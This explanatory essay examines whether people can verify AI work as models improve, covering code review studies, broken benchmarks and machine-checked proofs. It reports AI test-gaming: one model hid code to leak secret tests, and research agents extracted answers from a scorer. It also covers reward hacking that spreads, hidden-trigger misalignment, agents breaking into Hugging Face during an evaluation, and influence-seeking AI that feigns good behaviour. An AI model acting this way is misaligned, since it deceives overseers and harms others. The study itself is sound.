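Measured scores alone would hardly let a developer tell the last two models apart. The experiments on persuasion make the third case plausible, at least for graders who have little time and no special knowledge. A developer could check for it by slipping work with known errors into each round of grading. If graders caught fewer of the errors in newer models' work, part of the rise in scores would not reflect better work.

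Expert graders help, but they are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This matters because some developers cite accepted papers as proof that their systems can do research. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can leave the rejections out of any announcement.

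Researchers who can't afford expert review often measure something easier as a proxy for the ability. *Tastybench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* tests whether models can predict which research approaches will succeed, and judges success by how quickly a paper gathers citations. It ranks 200 papers on reinforcement learning and language models from early 2024 by that rate, which it describes as a decent measure that needs no experts. But citations also reflect the authors' fame and the field's fashions, and the benchmark leaves out most failures because it includes only papers with at least 20 citations. A model could also score well by remembering which papers became popular. Even a rapid rise in scores might therefore show only that models had become better at predicting citations.

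Each shadow evaluation also takes experts days of work, whereas a program can mark thousands of answers overnight. This is why Kirgis and colleagues ran only two. They plan to repeat the exercise with stronger models and more papers. Until someone has done this for several generations of models, there will be no curve for open-ended research to compare with the one for software.

Favaro and Clark's claim covers only the capabilities Anthropic can measure, and public evidence is limited in the same way. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks use narrow tasks such as fixing bugs, solving problems or writing reports. Scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, even across different subjects, so Epoch can combine them in one index. This could mean that a single general ability underlies them all, in which case hard-to-check abilities should be rising too, and Favaro and Clark's claim would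 be roughly right.

Epoch AI also offers a more mundane explanation, in which companies work on many subjects separately for each release, for example by buying training data for each subject. Abilities that nobody knows how to score would then get less of this work and could fall behind, as Ord believes they have. Some evidence suggests that the gains extend beyond what companies train for. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has kept secret and that developers are unlikely to have used in training, and they program almost as well in rare languages as in common ones. But a program can check the answers to all of these tasks, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how far the gains extend to work that is harder to verify.

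## Can people rely on the checks where models are strongest?

Automatic checks catch many of the mistakes models make in code and mathematics, but work that passes them is often not ready to use. Maintainers of open-source software who reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests would have rejected about half of it. Machine-checked proofs are much more dependable, but they cover only part of the mathematics models now produce.

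The hope that oversight will be easiest where models are strongest rests on two premises:

1. A model becomes very good at a task only if its developer had a good checker for that task in training.
2. People can use the same checker on the model's work after training.

If both are true, and people mostly delegate the tasks that models do best, then checking should stay easy for most delegated work. Code and mathematics seem to fit this pattern. The blogger mochenyang (2026) explains in *LLM's Verification Problem* that anyone can run a program to see whether it works, and a proof assistant can check a proof. An agent can also run these checks itself and revise its work until it passes.

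### A training signal and a decision to accept

Models can become capable without a good checker. They improved at software for years before RLVR came into wide use, and they can now out-persuade champion debaters, although persuasion has no correct answers to check against. Even when developers do use a checker, training can succeed when most of the answers it rewards are wrong.

Someone deciding whether to install a particular program can tolerate fewer mistakes from a check than training can. If a test suite passes one in twenty faulty programs, training may hardly suffer, but a bank that runs one of those programs could lose a lot of money. A model's skill at a task is therefore evidence that its developer had a usable training signal, but it doesn't show that anyone has a check reliable enough for accepting the model's work.

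Whether people can reuse a checker depends on what kind it is. An answer key only covers questions somebody has already answered. A test suite has much the same limitation. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 programming tasks that people have already completed, and its tests come from their solutions. A company that asks a model for a new feature has no such tests, so someone has to write them.

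The model could write the tests itself, but it might then repeat its own misunderstanding in them. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over £50, and the model takes this to mean £50 or more. It writes code that discounts an order of exactly £50 and a test that expects the discount, so the code passes the test with a mistake that costs the shop money.

A proof assistant is easier to reuse than software tests because it applies the same rules to every proof, including proofs of theorems nobody has proved before. Answer keys can hardly be reused at all.

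### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review of the same code. Programmers propose a change to a shared project by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The maintainer wants to know whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether others can understand it, and whether it includes documentation and its own tests.

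For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time it had taken to do the tasks from scratch. The agent had saved some work, but much less than one would expect from its test results. These were mature projects with high standards, so a company writing a small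 internal tool might have accepted more of the code.

The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the 296 had passed the benchmark's tests.

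Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

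Some of the rejections were for untidy code, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. Others were for changes that didn't fix the problem or that broke another part of the program, mistakes that people count on tests to catch. The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR expects better instructions and feedback to resolve many of the problems.

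Tests would become a worse guide over time if models were learning to pass them faster than they were learning to write acceptable code. METR found some sign of this. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These results are only weak evidence that the problem is getting worse, though there is strong evidence that tests overstate the quality of models' code.

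### Faulty tests

Tests can also fail good work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or task descriptions.

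The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail by choosing a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

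The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all the others were sound, a model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure real improvement.

Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, it recalled the name of an option from a software project's release notes. The tests required that option, but the problem description didn't clearly ask for it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

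OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year after a second audit. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

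A score of 80.3% means that the model passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. On the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. A model might pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, by submitting an incomplete solution that lenient tests accept, or by copying the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

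OpenAI's first audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, which suited it to finding tests that reject good work. METR mostly reviewed work that had passed, so it was better placed to find tests that accept bad work. Accepting bad work matters more for oversight because people may never look at that code again, whereas rejecting good code wastes the time of whoever investigates.

### Three time horizons for one model

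A check is even less reliable when the model tries to get around it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

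METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how the same attempts are scored. If time horizons double every four months, that difference is equivalent to a year and a half of progress.

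None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the results robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

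The two lower estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. Someone who looked only at which attempts passed would have estimated the model's horizon at more than 270 hours. A company that accepts an agent's code because the tests pass is in much the same position, unless someone checks how the agent passed them.

### Can better models do the checking?

Models that are good at writing code may also be good at finding faults in it. A Claude model now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge it. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of them before they reached users.

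Catching a third of these bugs is a good result, because they were hard cases that had all escaped Anthropic's engineers. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic's figure also doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which take up people's time and may lead them to ignore its warnings.

Even if automated review catches many bugs, more can get through as the amount of code grows. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If serious bugs were as common per line as before, and automated review caught a third of them, more than five times as many would get through. To hold the number steady, it would have to catch seven in every eight. The real increase is probably smaller, because much of the extra code may be in tools and clean-up work where a bug does little harm.

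In OpenAI's second audit, the AI agents found most of the same kinds of fault as the engineers did. OpenAI says that such problems used to be costly or impractical to find at scale. The two groups differed most on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers may have been too strict, but if they were right, the agents missed many of the faults that let bad work pass.

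### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a stronger kind of automatic check. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

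The proofs in these manuscripts may be harder for people to check than they were to find, although mathematicians have long assumed that checking a proof is the easier task. Lean makes checking easier because a mathematician who trusts it can read just the theorem's statement and definitions and skip the proof, which may be a hundred times as long.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest needed slower review. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, the kind of mistake Lean is very good at catching. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments or clarify their conditions. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased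 Model* noted that nobody had independently verified the claims.

Someone also has to translate each proof into Lean and check that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians care about. For an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped with the translation and took responsibility for the proofs being correct. Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either.

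This is the best evidence that people can keep checking work they couldn't have produced. But they can only check this way if they can state exactly what a correct result is. Programmers can do that for some software, such as a function that sorts a list, but it is much harder when the task is to make a website easier to use.

### More work than people can review

Checks that each take little effort can still add up to a heavy burden when models produce enough work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

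The company reached the target after ten months, and by the end about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
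|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

If all these changes are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that a person commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

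This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old human review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers did the job well enough. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later. They think their results rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one.

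The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, where the gains were largest. The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests for AI research software on the code-sharing website GitHub. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

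Each of these reviews may have taken as little effort as before, but the company's reviewers had far more of them to do. So people may not keep checking, even when each check is easy.

### When doing becomes cheaper than checking

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect this problem to spread through the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls quickly, while human time limits how far the second can fall. They call the growing difference between what machines can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap". The two costs divide work into four zones:

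| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

If the reassuring argument were right, training on checkable tasks would mostly move work into the Safe Industrial Zone. The economists agree that this describes the early years of AI, when people mainly used it for chat, pictures and short pieces of code they could check in seconds. But the economists expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow as agents take on longer tasks.

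Firms might stop checking work as it gets cheaper to do, because checking becomes a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a task costs $100 to do and $20 to check, and the cost of doing it halves every year while the cost of checking stays the same. After four years, doing the task costs $6.25, and the total has fallen from $120 to $26.25. Skipping the check would have saved 17% of the total at the start, but it now saves 76%. A firm that skips it can charge far less than a firm that doesn't, and has little reason to check if its customers or the public bear most of the harm from mistakes.

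These conclusions depend on the assumptions that the cost of automation will keep falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and that verification will remain limited by how fast people can think and how long they must wait to see results. They also depend on firms being able to avoid paying for some of the harm that unverified work causes. Finally, the economists assume that people learn to verify work by first doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. As evidence, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray cites research showing that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. This decline is consistent with the last assumption but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at verifying.

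Murray also reports that the economists cite the rise in SWE-bench scores from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year as evidence of a widening gap between what machines can do and what people can verify. METR's comparison with human review suggests that those scores overstate how much usable work the models could do. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from counting unusable work as done.

The most doubtful assumption is that verification must take human time. Lean already checks proofs automatically, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. If AI reviewers were equally dependable, the cost of verification would fall along with the cost of doing the work, and the gap between the two wouldn't have to widen.

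Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. If one reviewer catches 80% of bugs, an equally good second reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes would reduce the remaining bugs from 20% to 4%, but one with exactly the same blind spots would catch nothing more. mochenyang makes a similar objection about tasks such as translation, where checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. A model that can't do such a task reliably may not be able to check answers reliably either.

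Anthropic's finding about past incidents doesn't settle this disagreement. It shows that Claude can catch bugs that human engineers missed. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and it may be worse at noticing the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Anthropic could test this by repeating the analysis on incidents caused by code that Claude wrote.

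## What are the risks when models become competent at work nobody can check?

The main danger is that people will depend on models for work whose mistakes nobody notices until they are very hard to undo. For this to happen, the skills models gain on checkable tasks must carry over to other work, and people must delegate that work because the results look useful. The models' mistakes or unintended aims could then go unnoticed. There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

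### Relying on work that looks good

Suppose a town asks a model where to build its flood defences. The plan is clear, cites local records and costs far less than an engineering firm would charge, so the council adopts it. The defences have to withstand a flood that comes once in 50 years on average, and the chance that none comes in the first ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. By then the council may have used the model to plan roads and drains too, and let its own engineers go, without learning whether the first plan was any good.

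This can happen even if the model is no better than the engineers, as long as it is cheap and convincing. A bad model would probably do less harm, because the engineers would spot its mistakes and the council would stop using it. The risk is greatest when most of the work is good and the remaining mistakes are too subtle for reviewers to catch.

The risk also grows when many people use the same model. If 500 towns hire different engineers, the engineers will make different mistakes, but if all 500 use one model, the same mistake could be in every plan, and a single wet winter could expose it in dozens of places.

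AI companies are already handing a lot of work to AI models, though mostly work they can check. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic could count the errors, so it knew the fixes had worked. But people can lose track of what a model is doing even when they can measure the results. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

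Delegating work to AI may be difficult to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. A lack of alternatives can be a problem long before AI systems are that powerful. The town without engineers would struggle to change course even though no machine was resisting it.

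### A toy model of slow growth and ceilings

How soon models outrun human checking depends on how much skill transfers. In this toy model, every number is invented. Each new generation of models gains 10 points of skill at checkable tasks, on a scale with no upper limit. Skill at hard-to-check work starts at 20 and gains 10t points per generation, where t is the amount of transfer. People can judge the work reliably up to a skill of 60. After n generations, skill at hard-to-check work is

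20 + 10tn,

and it reaches the limit of human checking when n = (60 − 20)/(10t) = 4/t.

| Assumptions | Gain per generation | Generations until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Transfer of 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Transfer of 0.5, but skill levels off at 50 | 5, then 0 | never |
| Transfer of 0.5, and better tools raise the limit by 3 points a generation | 5 | 20 |
| Transfer of 0.2, plus 3 points a generation from training on graded open-ended work | 5 | 8 |

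With two generations a year, cutting transfer from 0.5 to 0.2 delays the problem from four years away to ten, which leaves more time to develop better checks. A ceiling below 60 would remove the problem, so it matters whether Ord is right that hard-to-check abilities may level off at a lower point. Weak transfer is less reassuring because developers can compensate by training directly on open-ended work, as the last row shows.

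It would be hard to tell in advance whether there was a ceiling. With transfer of 0.5, skill reaches 50 in the sixth generation whether or not it is about to level off. The two cases first differ in the seventh generation, one before the limit. Real abilities would probably flatten more gradually, which could give an earlier warning, but unreliable grading could hide it.

A ceiling also protects people only while they keep their ability to judge. If experienced reviewers retired without replacements, or had to rush, the limit might fall from 60 to 45. A model that levels off at 50 would then reach that limit in the fifth generation.

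Nobody can give real values for these quantities yet. The transfer ratios from Yin and colleagues' experiment can't serve as t, because they compare the effects of two kinds of training on the same benchmark. The limit of human checking also varies with the task, the reviewer and the time available.

### When the measure and the goal come apart

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Christiano, describes a different problem that a ceiling would not solve. Someone can try out many arguments to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but can't use the same trial and error to help Bob decide whether he should, because it may take years to find out whether Alice helped create the kind of society he wants. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

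Institutions already tend to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Christiano expected machine learning to make this worse, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for the ones that raise the score. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and people report half of them. Better policing that prevents a tenth of the crimes would lower reports from 500 to 450. A longer complaint form would lower them to 400 if it discouraged people so much that they reported only 40% of crimes. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports will choose the longer form.

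People would notice a trick that crude. A commenter on the essay argued that an AI system would have to try many such tricks, and people would have to fix each of them, before it found one that nobody noticed. Christiano agreed that people could fix the measures for a while. But he expected the system to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that repairing the measures would itself take trial and error, guided by another score. People might see that something had gone wrong but be unable to agree on what.

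This problem gets worse when transfer is weak. In the toy model, a ceiling of 50 keeps hard-to-check work within the range that people can judge, but skill at measurable goals still rises by 10 points a generation while skill at the harder goals behind them stays flat. Models would get better at winning Bob's vote without getting better at helping him think. The persuasion experiments fit this picture so far, since models already beat champion debaters at changing opinions and their listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The danger under weak transfer is that society ends up with very powerful ways of pursuing the wrong targets. This calls for different evidence than the danger under strong transfer, which is that models pass the point where people can judge their work.

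The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, because good performance would earn it more trust and responsibility. Tests for good behaviour might then favour the systems that were best at appearing well behaved. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such a system, but he gave a reason for hope. Training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle into doing roughly what people want before it became capable of this strategy.

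The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that a world halfway to disaster would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align AI further and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In his essay, he describes what failure would look like but doesn't claim that it is likely. The essay contains no experiments, so how convincing it is depends on whether people can keep improving their measures as fast as AI systems learn to exploit them.

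### Does bad conduct spread along with skill?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might become less trustworthy in other work too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely. This can start without anyone attacking or sabotaging the training. According to *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), ordinary feedback on verifiable tasks can reinforce rule-breaking even when the task states the rules. The same training also makes the model do more genuine work, so a developer who sees it completing more tasks could easily miss that it is also breaking more rules.

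*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement learning setting at Anthropic went on to misbehave in other ways. Safety training eliminated the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat, but much of it remained when the models worked as agents. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hacking is allowed, worked better and prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The idea is that a model with permission to exploit a test has less reason to learn that it should break rules in general. Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude.

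Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the misbehaviour or only hide it. They used a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write code with security holes without warning the user may also give dangerous advice or endorse extreme views in conversations unrelated to code. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of this insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked it general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a harmless instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

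| Training data | Bad answers to plain questions | Bad answers with the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | near zero | 0.41% |

Anyone who tested these models only with plain questions would have thought they were safe. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a bad answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

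Testers who don't know what is in the training data are unlikely to guess such triggers. Suppose one request in a thousand contains a trigger that produces bad answers 22.3% of the time, and the model behaves well otherwise. A test of 800 answers would have about a 16% chance of including at least one bad answer, while a million real requests would produce about 223 of them.

These experiments used small amounts of supervised training, in which models imitated deliberately bad examples. Reinforcement learning may have a weaker effect, since a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before it answers. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers instead of another model's, the share of bad answers under the strongest trigger fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the corresponding share for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.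 The team didn't test reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown how often ordinary RLVR leaves hidden misbehaviour of this kind.

An AI agent's attempts to learn about a scorer can cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. We can't tell from a single incident which part of their training led to this behavior.

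### Alignment research as a test case

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research needed to keep later models safe. This research is a good test case for the delegation argument because it is important and hard to check. A safety method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and studying today's models might not reveal this.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents one alignment problem that a program could score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the team studied a small version of the same situation. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong student to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is

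gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student that reached 64.6% would have recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reached 79.4% would have recovered 97%.

The human researchers and the agents did achieve those shares, but the accuracies here are invented. The models had to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

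The agents did better when the researchers gave each of them a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without this, most of them soon converged on a few similar ideas. Giving them a fixed research procedure made them perform worse than giving them none. The researchers supplied the problem, the score and the initial directions, and the agents designed the experiments.

The 97% overstates what the agents achieved, because they could have their answers to the final test scored as often as they liked. In some runs, they trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, and kept the copy that happened to score best. They also found a way to extract the correct answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right. If an agent changes one answer and the score rises to 701, the new answer is correct, and if the score falls to 699, the old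 one was. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure of.

On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

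The discoveries also carried over unevenly. The best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics. One of the more successful methods had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly. They didn't report a test of the best method at that scale, so it's unclear whether any of the agents' ideas would help with a commercial model.

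This is what we would expect from verifier's law. Once people had turned an alignment problem into a score, agents could improve the score quickly. But people still had to try the methods elsewhere to find out whether the score measured something useful. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

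So far, the researchers have needed much less time to understand the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because some of the ideas that score well may be very hard for people to verify. They suggest training agents to make their work understandable as well as to get results.

In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it made a model safer in long simulated conversations outside the benchmarks. These results are better evidence of transfer than the April study provided. But a deception benchmark can only count the deception it detects, so a method that stopped a model from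 deceiving people only in recognisable tests would also score well. The fishing-trip experiment shows that training can produce this pattern by accident. Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging".

If models eventually design their own successors, mistakes in that work could compound. Anthropic warns that rare misbehaviour might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. For example, a 1% rate that grew by half each generation would reach 58% after ten generations, while one that fell by a fifth each generation would drop to about 0.1%. Misbehaviour that tests overlook is the most worrying kind, because people would notice obvious misbehaviour at a rate of 58%. Anthropic adds that people might not manage to build the tools needed to tell whether the rate was rising or falling.

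### Is judging work easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, has long been more hopeful about oversight. In the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argued that judging work is easier than producing it, particularly in alignment research. People could then train a model to do research slightly better than their own by judging its attempts. An AI assistant could help them judge, which would be easier than the original task, and a second assistant could help check the first. In the toy model, this help raises the limit of human checking. With transfer of 0.5, the limit must rise by at least 5 points a generation for people to stay ahead permanently.

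Leike described experiments from his time at OpenAI that gave mixed results. In one, the team trained a model to point out bugs that people had planted in code. It missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did, and Leike estimated that the improvement was equivalent to that from a roughly 30-fold increase in pretraining compute. The model was meant to help people, but the evidence that it did so was weaker. When human judges had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them, those with the model's help did better on average, but the difference could have been chance.

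In another experiment, researchers trained a model to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became worse at telling whether it was right. The researchers then had an honest model try to find correct solutions and convince a small checking model of them, while a sneaky model tried to convince the same checker of wrong ones. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the honest model's solutions became easier and quicker for people to judge.

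However, the honest model solved fewer problems than it would have with ordinary training. As a remedy, Leike suggested letting the model think freely first and then write a clear solution for the checker, but the team hadn't tried this. The problems were easy and the models were small, but the result suggests that rewarding only correct answers can make a model's work harder to check, and that developers can counteract this by also training for clarity.

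Leike also discussed earlier experiments in which weak models taught strong ones. The students learned much more than their teachers knew on a range of language tasks, but little more when predicting which responses people would prefer. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models are more capable than the people giving it, although people differ from small models in many ways. The agents in the April study recovered much more of the gap on the same kind of preference task, so the earlier poor results were not a fixed limit, at least for small models.

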